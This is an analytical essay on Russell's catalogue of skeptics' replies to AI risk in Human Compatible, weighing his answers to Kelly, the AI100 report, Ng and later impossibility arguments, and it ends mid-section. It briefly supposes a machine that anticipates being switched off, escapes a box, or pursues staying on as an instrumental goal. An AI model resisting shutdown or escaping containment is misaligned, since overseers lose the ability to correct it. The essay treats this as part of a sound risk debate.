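# Stuart Russell's catalogue of replies to AI risk in Human Compatible, and whether it was fair to the skeptics

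## What was Russell responding to in 2019?

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* is a book for general readers about how people might keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. In its sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" (pages 145 to 170), Russell collects, sorts and answers the replies he had met from people who doubt that advanced AI threatens humanity. He calls these people "skeptics," by which he means those who argue that the risk from AI is negligible (page 169). The book came out in October 2019, and the same month the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum printed an extract from the chapter under a headline that fairly reflects its tone, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

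### How Russell came to the subject

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities have used. The AI researchers he complains about are his colleagues, which may explain some of his exasperation in the chapter.

Russell came to his view slowly. The first edition of the textbook he co-wrote, published in 1995, ended with a section headed "What If We Do Succeed?" It pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but, by Russell's account, reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, more people had begun to ask whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, though few of them were mainstream AI researchers. Russell writes on page 2 that by 2013 he was convinced the issue was possibly the most important one facing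 humanity.

That November he tried the idea out on an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies (perhaps in an asteroid strike or a pandemic), everyone lives forever, people invent faster-than-light travel, a superior alien civilization visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked the last because it would help humanity avoid catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if physics permits them.

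Russell's public commitment followed in April 2014, prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor played by Johnny Depp. National Public Radio wanted to interview Russell about the film, so he went to see it. On April 19 the Huffington Post ran a review he had written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. From then on, he writes on page 4, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed "a potential risk to my own species." The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge, drew attention to the article and identified three of its four writers, including Russell, as the group's advisers.

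The same four men also signed *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* in The Independent. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that the question was being neglected, and compared this to telling aliens who had announced they would arrive in a few decades to call when they got here. They found little serious research on the question outside four non-profit institutes.

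### The argument of the book

Russell writes on page 9 that AI researchers have always considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people give it one, and engineers build it to pursue that objective as well as possible. Russell calls this the *standard model*. He also finds it in other fields, where control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards. In this model, the designer writes a function U that scores outcomes, and the machine picks the available action with the highest expected U. Anything the designer left out of U has no weight in the choice.

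The second step is that people cannot write down everything they care about. Russell credits this point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 had just seen a checkers program learn to play far better than the man who wrote it. Wiener warned that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." Russell calls this the *King Midas problem*: the machine achieves the objective people gave it, but that objective was wrong. The name comes from the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold as well.

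On page 140 Russell illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. A car that took the order literally would reach 180 miles per hour. The passenger adds that the car must keep to the speed limit, and now it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to hold the maximum speed. It might also push other cars out of the way at the terminal. Each correction fixes one problem and exposes another, until after enough of them the car drives roughly as a skilled human would. The results are extreme because the objective counts every second saved but gives no weight to the passenger's comfort, so a good optimizer will sacrifice any amount of comfort to save a second.

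The third step is that a more capable optimizer does more damage when people leave something out of its objective. Driving is a simple task with local effects, and engineers can catch many faults in simulators or in test drives with a professional ready to take the wheel. For a machine that acts on the whole world, Russell writes, there are "no simulators and no do-overs." He thinks the weakness of machines has so far protected people from their own badly chosen objectives, since people could usually switch a machine off, correct it and try again.

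Russell cites social media as evidence that the protection is already weakening. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can get more of them by changing its users, because people with more extreme views tend to click more predictably. On page 9 he partly blames this effect for the resurgence of fascism. He spends about a paragraph on this very large causal claim, but the three steps do not depend on it.

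Most of the replies in the chapter depend on one of four further terms. *Superintelligence* means a machine that makes better decisions than humans across most real-world matters. It need not be conscious; Russell insists on page 17 that competence is what matters.

The *gorilla problem* is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines more intelligent than they are. The name refers to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago and whose future now depends on what humans allow. Russell holds that solving the King Midas problem would also solve this one, because machines that shared people's objectives would never come into conflict with them.

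An *instrumental goal* is something worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other goal. Staying switched on is Russell's main example, and money and computing power are others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence and goals are "orthogonal", like two axes at right angles, because a designer can change either without changing the other.

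Russell gives no date for success in AI. He writes on page 8 that it is not certain and is "quite unlikely" within the next few years, and on page 143 he concedes that nobody can prove that a machine able to improve its own design would set off runaway growth in intelligence. He also rejects a ban on research, which he considers costly and hard to enforce. He wants to replace the standard model with one in which machines are uncertain what people want, learn it from how people behave, and therefore accept correction.

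That proposal takes up the last third of the book, and the chapter on the skeptics comes directly before it. On page 144 Russell lists four possible responses to the prospect of superintelligent machines. People could retreat from AI research, deny that there is a risk, work to reduce the risk, or resign themselves and leave the future to the machines. He dismisses retreat as unlikely and resignation as the worst of the four. That leaves denial and reducing the risk, and he has to rebut denial before he can interest readers in his remedy. He opens chapter 7 assuming that he has done so.

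### The debate from 2014 to 2019

Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book made a detailed case for taking the risk seriously, and The Economist ended its review by calling the implications "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking." Russell opens his chapter with that line. Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also gave warnings that year, which reached far more people than the book did.

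In November 2014, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate one another, published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) argued that people had attached a kind of religious story to a set of useful techniques, and that the story did the harm. He asked his audience to imagine cheap drones that kill people. He said it makes no difference to the victims whether teenagers or an algorithm sent the drones, so society should worry about controlling the drones and stop worrying about the algorithm. Edge's publisher, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words. Russell and others commented, including Steven Pinker, Rodney Brooks and Kevin Kelly, whom Russell would later answer in the book.

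Four days later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, posted a rebuttal, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI complained that some of the participants had fallen for common misunderstandings and had probably not yet had time to read Bostrom, but allowed that they might be answering arguments they had heard from somebody else. So the quarrel over whether the skeptics were attacking the real case for AI risk was already five years old when Russell's chapter appeared.

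*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), Russell's comment in that exchange, already contained much of the later book. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he compared AI to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, and called for machines "provably aligned with human values." He added that no one in the field was asking for regulation of basic research. The catalogue of replies also has roots in one of his earlier talks, whose slides list "reasons not to pay attention." The first is "It'll never happen," which Russell countered with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933.

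In 2015 both sides hardened their positions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) brought the subject to AI researchers in one of the field's own magazines, and began with the unprecedented benefits that success could bring. Brockman had asked Edge's contributors what they thought about machines that think. The publisher's description of the resulting collection, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, recalls Hawking's headline-making remark that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." Brooks's answer, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, used the example of a program that correctly captions a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy to warn, as his title puts it, against mistaking performance for competence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think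 tank, mocked "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse by giving them its annual Luddite Award.

In 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not even possible. It was the first major report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term Stanford University project that tracks how AI affects people's lives. Russell writes that he had expected such a claim from philosophers, but not from AI researchers.

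Russell's complaint had changed by 2019. He and his co-authors had said in their article on *Transcendence* that hardly anyone was working on the problem. In the Spectrum extract, he says that a great deal of effort has gone into the subject, most of it into "various forms of denial." The table lists the people whose remarks matter most in what follows.

| Who | Position at the time | Remark that Russell takes up |
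|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker | Cognitive scientist and author | A "culture of safety" in advanced societies will take care of the risks |
| Yann LeCun | Deep-learning pioneer, director of AI research at Facebook | AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist, former director of MIT's AI laboratory | A program able to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing |
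| Kevin Kelly | Founding editor of Wired magazine | "Smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| Andrew Ng | Machine-learning expert, former Stanford professor | Worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars |
| Oren Etzioni | Chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI | Fear of AI repeats the weavers' fear of mechanical looms |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Facebook | To argue against AI is to argue against safer cars |
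| Authors of the AI100 report | Contributors to the Stanford study | Superhuman robots are probably not even possible |

The remarks Russell chose come from quite different kinds of sources. Kelly's comes from an essay on exactly this question, Zuckerberg's comes from a public spat with Musk, and the AI100 line is one sentence in a long report on other matters. Russell notes on page 169 that the debate had taken place in tweets and interviews as well as in books and academic papers. Some of it also took place face to face. In 2019 the organizers of a public seminar on AI billed Russell and Brooks for interviews on the same stage, with Kelly to run the discussion afterwards.

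## How does the chapter sort the skeptics' replies?

Russell writes that when he explains the risk to a technical audience, people's first thoughts begin with "But, but, but." He sorts these replies into three groups (pages 145–146). In *denial*, people claim that there is no real problem, or none worth attention now. In *deflection*, they accept that the problem exists but give reasons for doing nothing about it. In the third group, they accept the problem and propose an instant solution, in the form "can't we just do this?"

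Russell writes that reasonable objections may exist but that he has "yet to see such an objection," and he hopes readers will contribute to the debate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quoted that line and picked out the chapter as a highlight of the book. In the chapter, Russell quotes the blog's author, Scott Alexander, at the start of the pages on denial, and near the end credits him with summing up the debate "brilliantly."

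The table follows the order of the book.

| Group | Type | Claim | People named | Russell's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Instantly regrettable remarks | Calculators never took over the world, and similar | None | Skill at arithmetic is not intelligence |
| Denial | It's complicated | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Kevin Kelly | Humans dominate chimpanzees without beating them at everything |
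| Denial | It's impossible | Nobody can build superhuman AI | Authors of the AI100 report | They give no evidence, and betting against ingenuity has failed before |
| Denial | It's too soon to worry | Human-level AI is decades away | Andrew Ng, authors of the AI100 report | When to start depends on how long a solution takes |
| Denial | We're the experts | People who understand AI are not afraid of it | Oren Etzioni, David Kenny of IBM | Turing, Wiener and Minsky understood it and raised concerns |
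| Deflection | You can't control research | A ban would not work | None | Talk of risk is not a call for a ban |
| Deflection | Whataboutery | Talk of risks ignores the benefits | Etzioni, Mark Zuckerberg | Unless people deal with the risks, there will be no benefits |
| Deflection | Silence | Talking about the risks does harm | Authors of the AI100 report, Robert Atkinson, Steven Pinker | Safety depends on people pointing out what could fail |
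| Tribalism | (a diagnosis) | People argue badly because they are defending a camp | None | AI researchers should own the risks and work on them |
| "Can't we just" | Switch it off | People can cut the power | Alan Turing | The machine will have thought of that |
| "Can't we just" | Put it in a box | A sealed machine can only answer questions | None | No firewall yet stops even ordinary humans |
| "Can't we just" | Work in human–machine teams | AI will assist people, not replace them | Kenny | A team needs shared objectives, which is the unsolved problem |
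| "Can't we just" | Merge with the machines | People can become part of the AI | Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk | Needing brain surgery to survive suggests an earlier mistake |
| "Can't we just" | Avoid putting in human goals | Without human drives, a machine is harmless | Yann LeCun, Pinker, Rodney Brooks | Almost any goal makes staying switched on useful |

### From no risk to an easy fix

The groups are ordered from those who concede least to those who concede most. People who deny the risk concede nothing, so Russell has to show that the danger exists. People who deflect accept the danger, so Russell only has to show that work on it is possible and worth doing. People who propose an off switch accept both points, which leaves the engineering question of whether the switch would work.

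The types of deflection match the reasons for inaction that Russell lists on page 146. People who think the problem has no solution say that nobody can control research. Those who think something else matters more ask about the benefits. The rest think it best not to mention the risks at all. Atkinson, who directed the foundation behind the Luddite Award, argued in a 2015 debate that talk of risk was likely to cost the field funding.

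Russell is gentler with people who propose a fix. He writes on page 146 that some of their ideas come closer, "perhaps by accident," to the true nature of the problem. He thinks talk of human–machine teams moves the discussion forward a little, and at a workshop in 2018 he recommended a version of the box as a stopgap. He also includes himself among the people who look for an easy solution as soon as they understand the danger.

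Some of the people he cites in that group are not skeptics by his own definition. Turing mentioned the off switch while warning that machines might think better than people do. Musk wants to merge with the machines because he expects people to become useless, or pets, if they don't. Neither man thinks the risk is negligible, so the table is not a list of fourteen ways to be a skeptic.

The scheme sorts arguments rather than people, so one speaker can appear in several categories. A single letter to the US Congress from Kenny, a vice president at IBM, supplies examples of both "we're the experts" and human–machine teams. Etzioni appears under denial and deflection. Russell draws examples of "it's impossible", "it's too soon" and silence from the AI100 report. These three views are compatible, since someone can think a danger imaginary and also think that talking about it does harm.

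Some of the placements are debatable. People who say "It's too soon" deny the urgency of the problem more than the problem itself. Russell puts Pinker's remark about the "culture of safety" under silence because Pinker concludes that people should not call attention to the risks, but Pinker's premise that advanced societies will eliminate them sounds more like denial. LeCun's remark about self-preservation could also pass for denial, but Russell treats it as a fix because it amounts to advice to leave the instinct out of the design.

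Tribalism has its own heading on page 159, between deflection and the proposed fixes, though the index lists it under deflection. Russell uses it to explain why intelligent people give replies he considers poor, so it doesn't belong with the replies themselves. He has already used it to explain the AI100 report's claim of impossibility and the accusation that people who worry about AI are Luddites. He also applies it to opponents of technology, who in his view treat the risks as impossible to overcome and regard anyone discussing a remedy as a traitor.

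In the book, "deflection" covers only the replies that grant the risk and argue against acting on it, though people sometimes use the word for the whole catalogue. The type nearest to "don't anthropomorphize," which is not one of the book's headings, is "avoid putting in human goals." There, Pinker complains that people project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Russell would agree with part of the complaint, since his own argument doesn't depend on the machine having malice or ambition.

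### Five remarks without names

Russell deliberately withholds names only for the first type of denial. He attributes all five remarks to well-known AI researchers and explains on page 146 that a threat to someone's life's work can lead a thoughtful person to say things they might later want to retract. He adds a refutation to each remark, although he calls them "quite unnecessary."

One remark is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. A similar remark is that horses are stronger than people, yet nobody feels a need to prove that horses are safe. Both fail because superhuman arithmetic or strength does not make a calculator or a horse better than people at making decisions.

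The argument from history is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so by induction none will. Russell replies that there is a first time for everything, and before it there are no examples. The induction is also weak because every machine so far has been less capable than people at making decisions in general, so the historical record contains no evidence about machines that are more capable.

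The remark about infinity is that intelligence, like any physical quantity, cannot be infinite, so concerns about superintelligence are overblown. The conclusion does not follow, because a machine can be dangerous if it is sufficiently more capable than the people trying to control it. Russell adds that physics allows computing devices billions of times more powerful than the human brain, so any physical limit on intelligence is much too high to be reassuring.

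The remaining remark compares superintelligence to a black hole appearing near the Earth, which would end the species but is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. Russell asks whether people would still be so relaxed if most of the world's physicists were trying to make one. This is the most useful of his five refutations because it is the only one to show that superintelligence is the stated goal of a well-funded research field, not a random accident of nature. An estimate of the risk has to take that effort into account.

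Because the chapter doesn't give names or places for these replies, a reader cannot check whether the speakers meant them as serious arguments or as asides. These replies are the weakest material in the chapter, and the case against the other types doesn't depend on them.

### What changed in the magazine

The Spectrum extract has no three-part scheme. Russell puts all the replies under "various forms of denial," including those that the book treats as deflection or as proposed fixes. The clearest case is "switch it off." In the book, it is the first of the fixes (page 160), presented as what occurs to people once they have understood the danger. The extract places it straight after the regrettable remarks, as perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and the next paragraph turns to "other forms of denial."

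Either label can be right, because people use the same words for two purposes. Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides of a January 2017 talk, gives the reply as "Don't worry, we can just switch it off." Someone who says that denies there is a risk worth worrying about, whereas someone who asks "can't we just switch it off?" has accepted that there is a problem and wants to know whether switching the machine off would solve it. The answer is the same in both cases, but only the first speaker is a skeptic in Russell's sense.

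The extract also prints only three of the five regrettable remarks, those about calculators, history and infinity. Russell does not refute them there, saying that they hardly merit it and that he has met dozens like them in articles and at conferences. The extract omits the replies about putting AI in a box, human–machine teams, merging with machines, and "you can't control research". It presents whataboutery, without using that name, as a version of the charge of Luddism.

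Most of the cuts were probably made to save space, but they make the argument harsher. The extract omits Russell's statement that a reasonable objection might exist. It also omits his concession, on page 169, that what Brooks and Pinker say contains "useful clues", which he goes on to use in his own proposal. A reader who knows only the magazine version will think that he regards every reply as a refusal to face the problem.

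### Where the list came from

Others compiled such lists before and after Russell. Turing devoted much of his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" to answering people who held that intelligent machines were impossible. He answered Ada Lovelace, for example, who had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio have published their own catalogues since Russell's, Bengio's in 2024.

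Only the reply "it's impossible" comes directly from the objections in Turing's paper. Turing's opponents disputed whether a machine could be intelligent, while most of Russell's opponents accept that it could, at least for the sake of argument, and dispute whether that would be dangerous. Turing himself raised the danger in 1951, in the passage that mentions turning off the power.

Russell developed his own list in talks and included a version in his essay for *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection edited by John Brockman. The slides of three talks survive. *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* seems to be the oldest set. It is undated, but Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported a recent public lecture in Cambridge with the same title. *AI: The Story So Far*, also undated, lists nine replies. The 2017 slides list the same nine and one more.

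| Reply | *Long-Term Future* | *Story So Far* | *Provably Beneficial AI* | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It'll never happen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It's too late to stop it | Yes | No | No | No |
| You can't control research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You're just Luddites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under "we're the experts" |
| It's too soon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It's like overpopulation on Mars | No | Yes | Yes | Under "it's too soon" |
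| Give the machine no explicit goals | No | Yes | Yes | Under "avoid putting in human goals" |
| Use human–AI teams | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch it off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave out human goals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talk of risk is bad for funding | No | No | Yes | Under "silence" |
| Put it in a box | As a research idea | No | No | Yes |
| Intelligence has many dimensions | No | No | No | Yes |
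| What about the benefits? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Merge with the machines | No | No | No | Yes |

The *Long-Term Future* slides are the exception, because in them Russell corrects people who are too alarmed or too excited as well as people who are too calm. Before the four replies, he lists five misconceptions: that machines have an IQ, that this IQ follows Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip), that superintelligence is imminent, that the danger would come from armies of robots, and that machines would spontaneously turn malevolent. He notes that an internet connection would be enough for a machine to affect humanity, since humans do so with words.

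Two items moved to the skeptics' side between those slides and the book. Russell had himself objected to the idea of a machine IQ, citing a 2014 prediction in Harvard Business Review that machines would have a higher IQ than 90 percent of Americans by 2025. In the book he still thinks the idea misleading, but he criticizes Kelly for concluding that nothing can be smarter than a human. The slides list the box as one of several research directions, but Russell doubted whether a pure question-answering machine was possible without something inside it that decides what to compute. By 2019 he counted the box among the "can't we just" replies, though he still thought it worth pursuing.

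The two later sets of slides give the replies as a plain list, with a one-line answer to each. To the suggestion that designers simply leave out explicit goals, Russell answers that people need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel. The book introduced the division into denial, deflection and easy fixes. It also included several of the best-known quotations for the first time, because Russell was adding to the catalogue as the skeptics published. The notes to chapter 6 date Kelly's essay to April 2017, Kenny's letter to June, Zuckerberg's exchange with Musk to July and Brooks's article to October, all after the January talk.

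One of Russell's answers became more cautious between the slides and the book. In the slides, he answers "you can't control research" with a flat "Yes, we can," on the grounds that people do not genetically engineer humans. On pages 154 to 156 of the book, he first says that those who discuss the King Midas problem generally avoid proposing any limit on AI research. He then describes the genetic engineering precedent in more detail. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975 agreed to a moratorium on experiments that spliced genes between organisms, and then to safety guidelines. The US later banned federal funding for changes to the human germline, which future generations would inherit, and more than fifty countries outlawed such changes.

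Russell calls the lesson for AI "mixed." The consensus held almost completely until November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births. It lasted partly because germline editing is easy to identify, needs specialized equipment and human subjects, and belongs to a branch of medicine that governments already supervised closely. General-purpose AI has none of these features, and Russell concedes that nobody had yet devised a plausible regulation to curtail research on it.

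## Is superhuman AI impossible, meaningless or too far off to matter?

Russell names the people behind the other types of denial, so readers can compare his account with what they said. He quotes Kelly, the AI100 report and Ng accurately, but his summaries of what they meant are less reliable, mostly because he stops quoting before the argument is complete.

### Kelly and the missing ladder

Kelly (2017) begins "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" with the question audiences ask him most often, which is whether machines will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. He thinks this fear depends on five assumptions that nobody has evidence for, and he answers each with a "heresy." Russell quotes the first, that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

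Kelly's evidence comes mostly from animals. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that zoologists have no measure for ranking them. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent than humans in other ways. Kelly thinks machines are just as uneven. He expects them to surpass people in many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better."

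Russell accepts much of this, and on page 143 he doubts that anyone will ever measure machine intelligence on a linear scale. But he objects to the conclusion, first because a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the same point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and every major-league center fielder is far better than the blogger at all of them. Mathematically, comparing minds ability by ability gives a *partial order*, in which one mind ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Many pairs of minds can't be ranked this way, but some can, and for those "smarter" has a clear meaning.

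Russell's second objection is that Kelly's argument would also mean humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. He calls that conclusion "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it. Slate Star Codex admired the objection for showing that Kelly's argument proves too much.

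The example does show that one species can control another's future without beating it at everything, even if no one has a single scale for comparing them. That answers the charge, related to Pinker's doubts about the concept of superintelligence, that fear of it is just a confusion about measurement.

The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show which abilities gave humans their power. Perhaps it was planning, or language, or the capacity of large groups to pool what they know. A machine would have to outdo people at those things, and Kelly gives a reason to doubt that one machine will. He argues that engineers face tradeoffs, so a general-purpose mind will be worse than specialized ones at each task, and AI will develop into hundreds of narrow kinds of thinking. This is a prediction about engineering, which the chimpanzee comparison can't refute. Humans are an awkward case for it, though,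 since they are fairly general thinkers who are worse than squirrels at finding buried acorns but still decide what happens to the forest. Kelly also expects people to combine narrow systems into complex "societies of mind," and a combination could be as hard to control as a single machine.

A commenter on the Princeton post points out a more serious problem: baseball fans know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. According to the post, machines will overtake people gradually, one dimension after another. If so, there may never be a clear moment when people can decide that the danger has arrived.

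Russell is least fair to Kelly when he writes that "in a single stroke, all concerns about superintelligence are wiped away." Kelly concedes at the end of his essay that he could be wrong. He calls superhuman AI "a remote possible existential threat (and worthy of considering)" and agrees with the people who want to engineer friendly AI with values that match ours. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, arguing that people should support the B612 Foundation, which works on asteroid defense, but shouldn't let asteroids govern climate policy or city planning. Russell defines a skeptic as someone who thinks the risk is negligible, so Kelly, who thinks it is small but worth some effort, is a borderline case.

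Russell also ignores the other four heresies. One resembles the unnamed remark about infinity, but Kelly also asks a harder question: why should the limit of intelligence lie far above humans rather than at or just above their level? Russell's answer to the remark, about how much computing physics allows, is relevant to Kelly's question, but more computing power does not guarantee better decisions.

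The most interesting of the four is about what Kelly calls "thinkism," the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. Nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking, because the experiments take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If Kelly is right, a superintelligent machine would gain knowledge and power more slowly than in the usual stories of runaway self-improvement, and people would have longer to notice. Russell's argument could still hold, since he doesn't claim that a runaway is certain, but the chapter should have included that answer.

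### Did AI100 call human-level AI impossible?

Russell quotes AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which says that, unlike in the movies, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon ..." He reads this as a claim that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, and thinks it is the first time serious AI researchers have said so in public. He compares them to cancer biologists who reveal that they have always known there would never be a cure.

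The sentence comes from the first paragraph of the overview, just after the overview dismisses the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels as fiction. It is about a race of robots like those in the movies, is qualified with "probably," and doesn't mention human-level AI. Someone could think such a race impossible and still expect a computer program to plan better than people do.

Still, the report's wording invited the misreading. Most readers would take the sentence to mean that experts think superhuman machines will probably never exist, and Russell is right that the report gives no argument for that. It says that AI systems are specialized, that each application needs years of careful construction, and that nobody yet has a "general purpose" AI. These points support the claim that superhuman machines are "not on the horizon," but not the claim that they are impossible.

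The question was also outside the panel's assignment, and the offending sentence reads like introductory rhetoric. The panel's seventeen members had to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and they concentrated on eight areas, including transportation, healthcare and education. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the project's standing committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society* (2018) that they and their colleagues wanted to start conversations about how society might shape and share the technology.

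At least one member of the panel, Brooks, did not hold the view Russell attributes to the panel. In an essay in his series on the future of robotics and AI, Brooks wrote that human-level AI is "of course" possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field if he had thought otherwise. He added that people may not be smart enough to build it, and that if they are, it is much further away than others suppose.

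Russell's reply doesn't fully answer Brooks. Russell asks what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain." That is a good answer to someone who thinks superhuman machines would break a law of nature, but Brooks doubts that people can find the right arrangement. To answer that doubt, Russell relies on the example of Rutherford, whom Leo Szilard proved wrong in 1933 by thinking of the neutron-induced chain reaction. We can't tell from one famous failure how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Russell's better argument is on page 144, where he grants that the task might be beyond human ingenuity but says he wouldn't bet the human race on that.

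The next panel dropped the claim. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter of the 2021 report, describes early steps toward systems that learn without human labels, handle many tasks, and transfer skills between tasks. It judges that AI is still "very far" from human abilities in common sense, which includes understanding causes and drawing analogies, and adds that machines may never acquire general intelligence unless their makers tie them more closely to the physical world. A robot might meet that condition. The 2021 panel also came closer to Russell on the danger, writing that the prospect of losing meaningful control becomes more concerning as systems grow more capable.

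### Arguments for impossibility that give reasons

Better arguments came after Russell's book. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. To build it, they reason, engineers would need a mathematical model of the brain and central nervous system that a computer can run, but these form a complex dynamic system, and nobody can model such systems adequately. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) presented the book as an answer to Elon Musk, who had predicted in 2020 that AI would overtake humans within five years.

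Reviewers took Landgrebe and Smith's book seriously. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, called it formidable and its main argument original. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, thought it perhaps the strongest case anyone had made against human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose it after a search for the best technical book against imminent AI catastrophe. Landgrebe and Smith also attack the idea that intelligence consists of optimizing a reward. That idea is close to Russell's standard model, so they oppose him more directly than Kelly does.

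Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. It does not show that it is logically impossible, or that no other kind of theory could succeed.

The first step of the argument also looks weak. Engineers may not need a model of the brain to build something that outperforms it. Kelly, himself a skeptic, notes that birds inspired the first aircraft designers, but the planes that worked had propellers bolted to a fixed wing. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that any machine would still have to cope with a world full of complex systems that it can't model. But people can't model those systems perfectly either, and they get by with rough approximations. Weather forecasters use imperfect models and still do much better than guessing. To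 make better decisions than people, a machine would need better approximations than theirs, which is a much lower standard than perfection.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer who has a large sample of situations and what a person did in each. The engineer has to use machine learning to find a program that behaves like a human, though the program need only do noticeably better than chance. Using the theory of computation, they prove that this problem is *intractable*, meaning that as the situations become more complex, the time needed grows so fast that no realistic amount of computing would be enough.

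In a reply the same year, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how the situations and behaviors are distributed. Human behavior is highly structured, and a problem that is hopeless in general can be manageable in the cases that occur. Guerzhoy added that any learning system has built-in biases, which may suit the data it receives. The theorem also concerns copying people, while Russell's superintelligence has to outperform them, which it might do by different means.

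Russell's complaint that the deniers gave no reasons was a fair response to the sentence in AI100. It doesn't apply to these later writers, and his remark about betting against human ingenuity doesn't answer them. Any flaws in their arguments are in details he had no reason to discuss in 2019.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he made his remark about Mars, which he repeated for years. The fullest version is in a 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*. Ng said he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, crowding and pollution might be killing people who have settled there, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that it is "just not productive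 to work on that right now." He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that."

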